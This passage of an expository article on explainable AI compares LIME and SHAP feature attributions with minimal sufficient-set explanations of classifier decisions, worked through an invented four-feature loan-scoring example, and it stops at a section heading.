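# Feature-Attribution and Sufficiency-Based Explanations of Classifier Decisions

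## Two questions about a single decision

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. A bank can use one to sort loan applications into approvals and refusals, and a hospital can use one to sort scans into those with and without signs of a tumour. Many accurate classifiers are too complicated for a person to follow from input to output, so researchers in explainable AI build methods that explain single decisions after the fact. Two families are common. Feature-attribution methods, of which LIME and SHAP are the best known, give each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the decision. Sufficiency-based methods name a set of parts that was enough for the decision. For the same input and decision, the two can single out different parts of the input.

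### Features, scores and cut-offs

The parts of an input are its features. The features of a loan application might be income and years in the current job. Those of a text are usually words, and those of an image are usually pixels or patches of pixels. An instance is one complete input, with a value for every feature. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) describes a classifier as making a decision on an instance when it maps that instance to a class.

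Most classifiers make a decision by computing a numerical score and comparing it with a cut-off. In *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021), the score f(x) lies between 0 and 1, and the decision is positive exactly when f(x) ≥ T, where T is the cut-off. For example, an admissions classifier in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) computes the probability that an applicant belongs in the positive class and admits the applicant if that probability is at least 0.50.

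A score need not be a probability. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) deals with gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. In its toy example, two trees classify iris flowers as either *Iris setosa* or another species. For one flower the trees output −3 and −2, so the score is −5. Any score below the cut-off of 0 counts as *setosa*. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−score), turns the −5 into a probability of about 0.0067 that the flower belongs to another species, so the model is very confident. A score of −0.1 would give the same label with hardly any confidence.

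Some classifiers have a more complicated last step. A classifier with many classes usually computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest. A classifier with a "reject option", the subject of *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026), has two cut-offs and gives no label when the score falls between them. As Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) point out in *What made you do this?*, any particular decision can still be described as a score reaching a cut-off, given a suitable choice of both. With many classes, for example, the score can be the chosen class's lead over the runner-up, with a cut-off of 0.

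The running example is an invented lender whose classifier uses four features, each present or absent. A steady income adds 3 points to the loan score, a record with no defaults adds 2, long employment adds 2 and savings add 1. An absent feature adds 0. The lender approves the loan if the score is 4 or more.

| Feature | Points if present | Points if absent | The applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 3 | 0 | present |
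| No defaults | 2 | 0 | present |
| Long employment | 2 | 0 | present |
| Savings | 1 | 0 | present |

The applicant has all four, scores 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 8, and gets the loan.

### How much, what was enough, and what would have changed it

The applicant could reasonably want to know how much each of the four features counted. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, phrase this question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" The answer is a list with one number per feature. These numbers usually add up to the difference between the actual score and the score of a reference input.

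The other question is which features were enough for the approval. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, phrase it as "Which minimal facts about this example guarantee the same prediction?" The answer is a set of features with no numbers attached. One decision may have several correct sets, because different combinations of facts can each guarantee it. The set must be minimal because all the features together are always enough, so without this requirement the whole application would count as an explanation of its own approval. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one of its features would make it insufficient, but it need not be the smallest sufficient set.

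*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) makes much the same distinction between explanation by feature selection, which gives an answer to "Why?", and feature attribution, which gives each feature a value for its relative importance.

A third question, probably the one a refused applicant cares about most, is what would have changed the decision. One answer is a contrastive set, a minimal set of features that can change the decision if their values are allowed to vary. Another is a counterfactual, which also gives the new values, ideally the closest ones to the original that change the decision.

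A set of facts can be enough for a decision without being needed for it, as when either of two separate sets would have led to the approval on its own. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* therefore treats sufficiency and necessity as separate concepts, and argues that either one alone can fail to reveal which features a model relies on.

### What happens to the features left out

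Finding out how much savings counted requires comparing the score with savings to a score without them, and finding out whether income and employment were enough requires running the classifier on those two alone. Neither is straightforward, because most models accept only complete inputs. Covert, Lundberg and Lee observe in *Explaining by Removing* (2020) that a feature therefore can't simply be left out, and each method needs a convention for what replaces it.

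Covert and colleagues examined 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, and found that three choices describe each one: how it removes features, which model output it studies, and how it summarises the results. A list of numbers and a set of influential features are different ways of summarising the results. The removal method is chosen before the summary, and an attribution and a sufficient set can use the same one. The choices of removal method and output together determine the value function, which gives the output the model is taken to produce when only some features are known.

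The left-out features can be treated in three main ways, and *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) uses these to sort sufficient sets into baseline, probabilistic and robust ones. A decision tree from Chagas and colleagues shows how much the three treatments can differ. For people aged 30 or over, the tree outputs −1 if their income is at least 50,000 and +1 if it is lower. If this tree is the whole classifier, with its cut-off at 0, a 40-year-old who earns 60,000 scores −1 and gets a negative decision. Was their age alone enough for that decision?

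One way to test whether the age is sufficient is to replace the income with a fixed value, called a baseline, and run the tree again. With a baseline of 70,000, the score stays at −1 and the age looks sufficient. With 40,000, the score becomes +1, the decision flips, and the age looks insufficient. The result depends on the baseline, and there is often no obviously right one. Common choices are zero, the average value in the data, or a grey patch for part of an image, which is how LIME handles images. For language models, a more natural choice is a special placeholder for a missing word, which many of them learn to handle during training.

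Suppose we sample many incomes and average the tree's outputs. If 70% of the incomes are 50,000 or more, the average score is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4. Attribution methods normally use this average, as SHAP does. A probabilistic sufficient set depends instead on how often the decision stays the same, here 70% of the time, and whoever sets the required probability decides whether that is enough.

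It also matters whether one draws the incomes from the whole population or only from people who share the fixed features, in this case other 40-year-olds. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent, which age and income are not. Covert and colleagues argue that only the second version is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. But it is harder to compute, and KernelSHAP, a practical implementation of SHAP, uses the first.

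*Every possible value.* This test requires the decision to hold whatever the income is. The requirement is not met here because an income of 49,000 would change the decision, however rare such incomes may be. The same tree outputs 3 for anyone aged 25 to 29, so a 27-year-old's age alone would pass all three tests. Some researchers allow any value, while others limit the range to values within a small distance of the actual input. When the score is a plain weighted sum, the whole range is easy to check. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* shows that a positive decision holds across the range if the lowest score that the left-out features can produce still clears the cut-off.

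The choice of how to fill in a feature's value matters less for some models. Carter and colleagues note that, with a linear model, using the feature's average changes the score by the same amount in expectation as sampling its values from the data. They also found the two methods roughly equivalent for the neural networks they tested.

The loan score is simpler still because an absent feature adds 0 and no feature subtracts points, so a baseline of 0 is also the worst case. If a set of features keeps the score at 4 or more when the others are 0, it does so whatever values the others take. This simplifies the arithmetic but is a little misleading about real models, where a feature can raise the score in one context and lower it in another. Replacing some values and keeping others can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, which makes it harder to judge whether an explanation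 is true of the model.

### The name "threshold explanation"

A threshold explanation is a minimal set of features, or a part of an image, that keeps the score at or above a chosen cut-off when the rest of the input is masked. Masking a feature means replacing its value so that the model gets no information from it. The idea is well established, but the name is not, so searching for it will turn up little. Most papers use the terms "sufficient input subsets", "sufficient reasons" or "rationales".

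The closest match is the "sufficient input subset" of Carter and colleagues. They replace every feature outside the set with its average value and require the score to still reach the cut-off. They also call the subset a rationale, a word other researchers had already used for the parts of a text that lead a model to its output. Work from 2026 also puts cut-offs on the score. Chagas and colleagues let the user set a minimum confidence and call the result a "confidence-aware abductive explanation". *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* requires the score to stay above the upper of its two cut-offs and keeps the older term "abductive explanation".

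*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) uses "threshold" in a second sense, to mean the share of cases in which the prediction has to hold. This threshold is a probability and does not measure the size of the score. A set could meet a 95% threshold even if the score is only just above the cut-off in nearly every case.

| Term | What the kept features must secure | Treatment of the rest | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
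| Sufficient input subset, rationale | A score at or above the cut-off | Fixed baseline (average values) | Carter and colleagues |
| Sufficient reason | The same decision | Any of the three, stated by a prefix | Bassan and colleagues |
| Probabilistic sufficient reason | The same decision with at least a chosen probability | Sampled values | *Unifying Formal Explanations* |
| Abductive explanation | The same decision | Every possible value | Létoffé and colleagues |
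| Confidence-aware abductive explanation | The same decision and a minimum confidence | Every possible value | Chagas and colleagues |

Authors use these terms more loosely than the table suggests. Many use "sufficient reason" without a prefix to mean the version that holds for every possible value. That version is also called an "abductive explanation" or a "prime-implicant explanation", a term from logic.

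### Faithfulness and stability

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation is true of the model it explains. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst combination for the judge, because it encourages trust in reasoning the model never carried out. Jacovi and Goldberg also found that the field had no consistent formal definition of faithfulness, and they recommended measuring it by degree because practically every method would fail a strict yes-or-no standard.

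Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when nothing that should matter has changed. The usual test, which *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) helped to establish, is whether similar inputs get similar explanations. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) objects that this test assumes the model behaves similarly on similar inputs, which it may not. In the decision tree above, two people aged 29 and 30 who each earn 60,000 are nearly identical inputs. But the tree outputs 3 for the younger and −1 for the older, and it uses income only for the older, so faithful explanations of the two outputs should differ.

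## What the numbers from LIME and SHAP mean

For the loan applicant's score of 8, LIME and SHAP both return 3, 2, 2 and 1, the points that each feature adds. For the approval, they return different numbers. An approval is a yes or a no, so no fixed amount per feature adds up to the right answer for every application. Each method still produces four numbers, using its own rule.

### LIME fits a simple model around one input

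Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* A classifier that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply for inputs close to a particular input. LIME runs the classifier on many altered copies of that input, fits a small linear model to the results, and gives the linear model's coefficients as the explanation.

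LIME first describes the input as a list of parts, each marked 1 if present and 0 if absent. In a text the parts are words, even if the classifier works on something less readable, such as word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words). In an image they are superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), and LIME makes a superpixel absent by greying it out. The original input has a 1 for every part.

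LIME then makes the altered copies. For each one, it randomly picks how many parts to keep and which ones, and represents the copy as a string z′, with 1s for the parts it keeps and 0s for the parts it removes. It turns z′ back into a text or image z and runs the classifier on z to get an output f(z), usually the probability of one class.

Copies that resemble the original should count for more, because the explanation only has to hold near this input. Each copy gets a weight:

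π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D(x, z) is the distance between the original x and the copy z, and σ controls how fast the weight falls as the distance grows. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text and straight-line distance for images.

The small model is a weighted sum, g(z′) = b₀ + b₁z′₁ + b₂z′₂ + …, with one coefficient per part. LIME picks the coefficients that minimise this loss:

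Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

LIME measures the small model's error as the squared gap between its output and the classifier's, summed over all copies, where the copies closest to the original input count most. Hundreds of coefficients are hard to take in, so LIME limits the explanation to K parts. Because finding the best K parts exactly is too slow, LIME selects them with lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refits the weighted sum on those parts alone.

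The time needed to compute an explanation depends mostly on how long the classifier takes to run. In 2016, with 5,000 copies per explanation, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees. Explaining a prediction from Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes per image.

"Why Should I Trust You?" describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME gave high coefficients to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy alone would not have revealed that the classifier was relying on such words.

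Ribeiro and colleagues also describe cases that LIME can't handle. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of visible and greyed-out patches can express the reason. If the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no linear model will fit it well there. They suggest measuring how well the small model fits the copies and showing the user the result too.

### LIME on tables of numbers

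For tabular data, LIME has to define what it means for a continuous feature such as income to be "present". *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses the standard code's default method, which splits the range of each continuous feature into four bins at quantiles of the training data. To make an altered copy, the code picks a random bin for each feature and then a random value inside that bin. The feature counts as present if the new value is in the same bin as the original. A coefficient therefore applies to a condition such as "income is between 40,000 and 60,000", not to income in general.

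Garreau and von Luxburg examined whether LIME's explanations make sense for models that a person can already understand. For a linear model, they do. With enough copies, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and a feature that the model never uses gets 0 apart from sampling noise. For a decision tree, the coefficients can be misleading when LIME's bins don't line up with the tree's splits.

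Covert and colleagues raise a different objection, arguing that tabular LIME does not really remove a feature when it treats it as absent. LIME replaces the feature's value with one from a different bin, so the replacement still carries some information about the original value.

*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows a similar effect for a linear image model when absent superpixels are replaced with black (pixel values of zero). Each superpixel's coefficient is then the sum, over its pixels, of the model's weight times the pixel's value, for any σ. A superpixel that was already black therefore gets a coefficient of 0, however heavily the model weights that region.

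### The loan decision as a linear fit

There are only 16 ways to keep or drop four features, so LIME can fit its small model to all 16 combinations instead of a random sample. The score is already a weighted sum of the features, so the small model fits it perfectly under any weighting of the combinations. The coefficients are 3, 2, 2 and 1, and b₀ is 0.

When f represents the decision, it is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. Nine of the 16 patterns reach the cut-off of 4. Seven of them have a steady income and at least one other feature. The other two have long employment and no defaults, one with savings and one without.

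If every pattern has equal weight, the coefficient of a feature is the approval rate among the eight patterns that keep it, minus the approval rate among the eight that drop it. For steady income:

7/8 − 2/8 = 5/8

No defaults and long employment each get 6/8 − 3/8 = 3/8, and savings get 5/8 − 4/8 = 1/8. The constant b₀ is −3/16. For the actual applicant, the small model therefore outputs −3/16 + 12/8 = 21/16, although a decision can't exceed 1. The model accounts for about 70% of the variance in the 16 decisions.

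In game theory, these four coefficients are called Banzhaf values, after a measure of each member's power in a voting body. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) credits Hammer and Holzman with proving that an equally weighted linear fit produces them. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) uses this result to estimate the values quickly for large models by solving the regression on a small sample of the patterns.

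LIME gives near copies more weight than distant ones, so its coefficients differ from those under equal weighting. If each dropped feature halves a copy's weight, the coefficients become 14/27, 8/27, 8/27 and 2/27, or roughly 0.52, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.07. If σ is so small that only the full application and the four copies missing one feature affect the fit, every coefficient is 0. The applicant scores 8, and dropping any one feature leaves at least 5, so all four copies still get the loan. Garreau and von Luxburg also found coefficients that vanish at particular settings of σ. A LIME coefficient for a decision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing σ. The coefficients also vary somewhat from run to run because LIME normally samples its copies.

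### SHAP divides up a difference

*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) illustrates the all-zero problem with the expression "1 OR 1", which is true. Hiding either 1 leaves the result certainly true, so a method that hides one value at a time wrongly assigns both values a contribution of zero.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's remedy was to consider every subset of the features. For each subset, they calculated the expected output when only those features' values are available, averaging evenly over the possible values of the rest, and subtracted the expected output when no values are available. Take the OR of two features that are both true. The expected output is 3/4 when neither value is available and 1 when at least one is, a rise of 1/4. By symmetry, each value gets half of the rise, or 1/8. They proved that their rule for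 dividing the difference is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley had published in 1953 as a way of sharing out what a group produces.

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the idea with a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees turn up. To work out what to pay one employee, take each possible group of colleagues and compare the profit with and without that employee. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these differences. For features, the value function v(S) takes the place of the profit, with S as the set of available features. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is:

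φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, and |S| is the number of features in S. If the features are added one at a time in a random order, the factor with the factorials is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i. So φᵢ is the average change in output when feature i is added, taken over all possible orders.

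For the loan decision, take the all-absent application as the baseline. It scores 0 and gets a refusal. The four features can arrive in 24 orders, and in each order exactly one arrival turns the refusal into an approval. Steady income does so when the features before it add up to 1, 2 or 3 points. Those can be no defaults alone, long employment alone, savings alone, or savings together with either of the other two. That makes five sets, each with a weight of 1/12. Two of the weights in full:

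- {savings}: 1! · 2! / 4! = 2/24 = 1/12
- {no defaults, savings}: 2! · 1! / 4! = 2/24 = 1/12

The Shapley value of steady income is therefore 5/12. Long employment and no defaults are each decisive in 6 of the 24 orders, so each has a value of 1/4. Savings are decisive only in the 2 orders where steady income comes first and savings second, so their value is 1/12.

| What the numbers explain | Steady income | No defaults | Long employment | Savings | Sum |
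|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, linear fit or Shapley values | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Decision, linear fit, equal weights | 5/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 3/2 |
| Decision, linear fit, weight halved per dropped feature | 14/27 | 8/27 | 8/27 | 2/27 | 32/27 |
| Decision, Shapley values | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1 |

### The axioms, and a gap in one proof

The usual argument for Shapley values is that no other rule has all of the following properties. Štrumbelj and Kononenko list four:

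- **Efficiency.** The values add up to the difference between the full output and the output with no features. In the loan decision they add up to 1.
- **Symmetry.** Two features that make the same difference to every set get the same value, as no defaults and long employment do.
- **Dummy.** A feature that never makes a difference gets 0.
- **Additivity.** If v is the sum of two value functions, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs. This is useful for models that add up many trees.

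Shapley values have all four properties, while the equally weighted fit has all but efficiency. The fit's coefficients for the loan decision add up to 3/2, so we cannot read them as shares.

SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", comes from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They noticed that six existing methods, including LIME, explain an output with the same kind of formula, a constant plus one number for each feature that is present. They concluded that, among methods of this kind, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. Local accuracy means that the constant and the numbers add up to the model's actual output. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets 0. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature makes at least as much difference as before in every context, its number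 does not fall. They also concluded that LIME's choice of weights breaks local accuracy, consistency or both.

The proof has a gap because Lundberg and Lee wrongly claimed that symmetry follows from their other conditions. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample. In a model that multiplies three features, all equal to 1, Shapley values split the credit equally among them. A method that always adds the features in one fixed order gives all the credit to the last feature, yet it still satisfies the three conditions. The gap is easy to close by also requiring symmetry, and few people would defend an arbitrary fixed order.

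Their larger complaint, which is harder to fix, is that the axioms determine how to divide up a given value function but not which value function to use.

### How software computes Shapley values

The formula needs the model's output for every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Computing Shapley values can be hard even for simple models. The loan decision has the form of a weighted voting game, in which members with different numbers of votes must reach a quota. Létoffé and colleagues note that computing Shapley values for such games is #P-complete, which means no efficient general algorithm is known. Workable algorithms exist when the votes are small whole numbers, as the points are here.

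For arbitrary models, Lundberg and Lee proposed Kernel SHAP. It fits a linear model to keep-or-drop patterns just as LIME does, but with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. With M features, a pattern that keeps s of them gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. In the loan example, patterns with one or three features get 1/4 each and patterns with two get 1/8. The formula divides by zero for the empty pattern and the full one, so their weights are infinite. In practice this means that the fit must match the classifier exactly at those two points, and *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) writes the problem that way, with the two exact matches as constraints. Solving it for the loan decision gives 5/12, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/12 again.

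LIME gives a copy less weight the further it is from the original, whereas Kernel SHAP's weights are symmetric, so a copy with one feature left counts as much as a copy with one feature missing. Kernel SHAP is therefore less local than its similarity to LIME suggests. With many features, it has to sample the patterns of present and missing features, so its output is an estimate.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley values for decision trees without evaluating each feature subset separately. It moves down each tree once, tracking what share of all feature subsets would end up at each leaf. It keeps separate counts for subsets of different sizes because the Shapley weights depend on size. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives its running time as proportional to T·L·D², for T trees with L leaves and a maximum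 depth of D. Applying the Shapley formula directly takes time proportional to T·L·M·2^M, where M is the number of features. With 30 features and trees of depth 6, T·L is multiplied by 36 in TreeSHAP and by about 32 billion in the direct calculation. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) later reduced the D² to D.

Neural networks have no such shortcut in general. Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP computes Shapley values for small components of the network and passes them backwards, layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the result depends on how the network arranges its calculation. If a network multiplies three features as (a × b) × c, Deep SHAP gives c half the credit and the others a quarter each. If it multiplies them as a × (b × c), half the credit goes to a instead, although the function is the same.

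### One model, several sets of Shapley values

A feature's Shapley value depends on the value function, which defines the model's output when that feature is missing. Sarpong and Commey call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based attribution. Three value functions are common.

Baseline Shapley values use a fixed baseline, marginal ones sample from the whole population, and conditional ones sample only from cases that share the known features. The names vary. For example, *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) calls the marginal version "interventional".

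Suppose that half of the lender's applicants have a steady income, and that exactly the same people have long employment. Independently of that, 90% have no defaults and half have savings. The average score is 1.5 + 1.8 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.8. The same applicant, with the same score of 8, now has three different sets of Shapley values:

| Value function | Reference score | Steady income | No defaults | Long employment | Savings |
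|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (all absent) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Marginal | 4.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Conditional | 4.8 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

The clean record drops from joint second place to last when the reference is the average applicant, because nearly everyone has one. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with a marginal value function, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its actual value and its average. The clean record's Shapley value is therefore 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2.

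The conditional version gives income and employment equal credit, although income is worth 3 points and employment 2. Among these applicants, learning either fact reveals the other, so whichever comes first raises the expected score by 2.5 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives 1.25 each. If the lender stops awarding points for employment, the marginal values become 1.5 for income and 0 for employment. The conditional values become 0.75 each, so employment gets credit even though it no longer affects the score.

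With real data, too, features that a model does not use can have nonzero conditional Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients that used only 3 of the 10 available features, but the other 7 also had nonzero conditional Shapley values. Chen and colleagues describe a model of mortality risk that did not use body mass index. The index was still highly important according to its conditional Shapley values, because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure.

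Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. Someone debugging the lender's code wants to know that employment plays no part in it. Someone checking for discrimination may want to know that a model with no ethnicity field still tracks ethnicity through the applicant's postcode, which the conditional version can reveal. *InstaSHAP* (2025) favours the conditional version, arguing that the other two overemphasise the model's algebra at the expense of the data's statistics. Chen and colleagues recommend the marginal version for learning how the model's formula works and the conditional version for learning what information it depends on. That seems the most sensible position, provided that whoever reports the numbers also says which version produced them.

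Conditional values are also much harder to compute. To condition on a height of 5.879 feet, one needs other people of exactly that height, and the data may contain none. Sundararajan and Najmi show that in the extreme case, where every value in the input is unique in the data, a single feature is enough to identify the input. The first feature added is then credited with the whole difference in every order, so all the features get equal Shapley values, whatever the model does. Practical methods therefore group similar values or train a second model to estimate the missing outputs, and Chen and colleagues warn that the error is difficult to measure.

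The marginal version avoids that difficulty but feeds the model unrealistic combinations of values, such as long employment with no income. The baseline version also produces unrealistic combinations, and it requires choosing a baseline. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a linear model uses height, weight and gender, and the baseline is zero for everything. If men are coded as 0, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0. If men are coded as 1, the same man's gender gets −10, even though the model is equivalent. An average baseline removes that discrepancy but represents a person who is half male and half female.

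Being able to choose the baseline can help when explaining a refused loan. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant can't change, such as age. Those features then get 0, and the whole difference goes to features the applicant could change.

The two variants of TreeSHAP differ on this same point. One uses a sample of reference inputs and computes marginal values exactly for that sample. The other follows the tree and, at each split on a missing feature, averages the two branches, weighted by how many training examples went down each. Covert and colleagues describe this as a rough approximation to the conditional version. Two people can therefore run TreeSHAP on the same tree and input and get different numbers.

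### What each number does and doesn't say

A LIME coefficient is a slope of the small model. In the equally weighted fit, the coefficient of 5/8 for steady income means that the small model's output is higher by 5/8 when steady income is present than when it is absent. The coefficient describes the lender's classifier only to the extent that the small model fits it, and here the fit leaves about 30% of the variance unexplained.

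A feature's Shapley value is its share of the difference between the output being explained and a reference output. The 5/12 for steady income means that, under Shapley's rule, this feature gets five twelfths of the change from refusal to approval when the reference is an application with all four features absent. A different reference can change both the difference and the shares.

Without a steady income, this applicant would still score 5 and get the loan, so the output would not fall. The Shapley value of a steady income is still 5/12 because it averages over situations in which other features are missing too, and the applicant is not in any of those.

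A LIME or SHAP number doesn't show whether a feature was enough for the decision or whether the decision needed it. Two classifiers with two features each can serve as an example. The OR classifier returns yes if at least one feature is present, and the AND classifier returns yes only if both are. Each classifier gets an input with both features present, and the baseline has both absent.

| | OR classifier | AND classifier |
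|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Coefficients of an equally weighted fit | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Is one feature enough? | Yes | No |
| Does the decision need both? | No | Yes |

The numbers are identical for OR and AND, even though the answers about sufficiency and necessity are opposite. The constant in the linear fit differs (1/4 for OR and −1/4 for AND), but explanations usually show only the coefficients. Létoffé and colleagues show that SHAP can also give 0 to a feature that settles the decision by itself.

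Steady income has the largest value in the loan decision under both LIME and SHAP, but it is neither sufficient nor necessary for that decision. On its own it scores 3, which is below the cut-off, and the other three features together score 5 without it, which is enough to pass.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

The definitions stay the same when the classifier is a large language model, but calculating the numbers takes more computation because each keep-or-drop pattern requires a separate run of the model. Recent work has mostly focused on reducing the number of runs.

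One way to make exact Shapley values practical to compute is to use fewer, larger features. *Shapley in Context* (2026) explains risk scores that a language model gives to the "risk factors" section of American companies' annual reports. For firms in the S&P 500, that section averages about 13.5 pages under five headings. Treating each heading as a feature gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations of included and omitted headings, few enough to run them all. However, a heading's value does not show which sentence under it mattered. Splitting the same section into 20 passages would give finer detail but take more than a million runs.

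Sampling avoids the full count but still takes a lot of computation. According to *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which applies Shapley values to models that take both images and text, an accurate Kernel SHAP estimate can need thousands of model runs for a single input, which is impractical for such models. The paper instead uses FastSHAP, which trains a separate network to predict the Shapley values. The training is computationally heavy but happens only once, and each explanation then takes a single pass through the new network. A correction shifts the predicted values so that they are guaranteed to add up to the right total, though the individual values are still predictions and may be wrong.

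*TokenShapley* (2025) attributes a language model's output to individual tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads. There are too many tokens to run the model on every subset, so *TokenShapley* computes Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour model instead. This model predicts from the most similar stored examples, and its exact Shapley values are quick to compute. Because the values are exact for the nearest-neighbour model, how well they explain the language model depends on how closely the two models agree.

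Language models pose a further difficulty because, unlike the loan classifier, they can give different answers to the same prompt. Shapley values add up to the total because, in each ordering, the output after adding one feature is also the starting point for the next, so the intermediate outputs cancel. If the model runs again on the same features and answers differently, they no longer cancel. *llmSHAP* (2025) compares several ways of dealing with this. Storing the first answer to each pattern and reusing it restores all the Shapley properties and saves runs, but makes the model look more predictable than it is in use. Running each pattern several times and averaging the results gives steadier values, though they may still not add up exactly. Considering only a sliding window of neighbouring features is faster, especially with a small window, but the Shapley properties then hold only approximately.

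## Sets of features that guarantee a decision, or nearly do

With a steady income and no defaults, the loan applicant scores at least 5 points, so the lender approves the loan whatever it finds out about employment and savings. These two features are a sufficient set in the strict sense. In general, a set S of features is sufficient for the decision on an input x if

decision(z) = decision(x) for every input z that matches x on S

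The features outside S can take any values, however unusual. The applicant has four minimal sets of this kind, from which no feature can be dropped:

| Minimal sufficient set | Score if everything else is absent |
|---|---|
| Steady income, no defaults | 5 |
| Steady income, long employment | 5 |
| Steady income, savings | 4 |
| No defaults, long employment | 4 |

No single feature is enough, since even income scores only 3. Savings paired with no defaults also scores only 3, as does savings paired with long employment. Any larger set that reaches 4 contains one of the four pairs in the table.

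### Diagrams, solvers and complete reasons

*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) introduced these sets as "prime-implicant explanations". Its method converts the classifier into a decision diagram, a flowchart that checks one feature at a time and ends in a yes or a no. The diagram makes the same decision as the classifier on every input, and an algorithm can compute the sufficient sets from its branches. One classifier in the paper predicted the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes, and its diagram had 630 nodes. One Republican's classification had 30 minimal sufficient sets. The two smallest contained nine votes each, so either set guaranteed the label regardless of the member's other seven votes.

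Such diagrams can become very large. For a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features as independent within each class, the worst-case size doubles with every two yes-or-no features added. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) instead wrote the model as a list of constraints, such as the equations of a neural network's units, and passed the list to a general-purpose solver. To test a set of features, the solver searches for an input that matches the original on those features but gets a different decision. If it proves that no such input exists, the set is sufficient.

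They tried this on the same congressman's votes with four small neural networks, and found minimal sufficient sets of three to five votes. They suggested that neural networks may generalise better than Bayesian networks. But the sets explain different models, so comparing their lengths doesn't show which explanation method is better.

Darwiche and Hirth's *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) adopted the name "sufficient reason" and combined all the minimal sufficient sets for a decision into one logical condition, the complete reason. For the loan, the complete reason is "income and at least one other feature, or no defaults and long employment". This is useful when there are too many sets to list, since their number can grow exponentially. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) points out that the complete reason can still be compact, and that an algorithm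 can compute it in linear time for classifiers in a suitable form.

Minimal sufficient sets can also reveal bias. In an example from Darwiche and Hirth, a college admits applicants who pass the entrance exam and also have high grades, work experience, a previous application or a rich hometown. Susan passed the exam and has high grades and a rich hometown, but no work experience or previous application. Exam and grades are one minimal sufficient set, and exam and hometown are another. Susan's admission does not depend on her hometown, because her grades would have been enough. But because the second set is minimal, the exam alone is not sufficient, so some applicant who passed it was rejected. That applicant would have been admitted with a rich hometown, so the classifier gives different decisions to two applicants who differ only in hometown.

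### Finding one set by deletion

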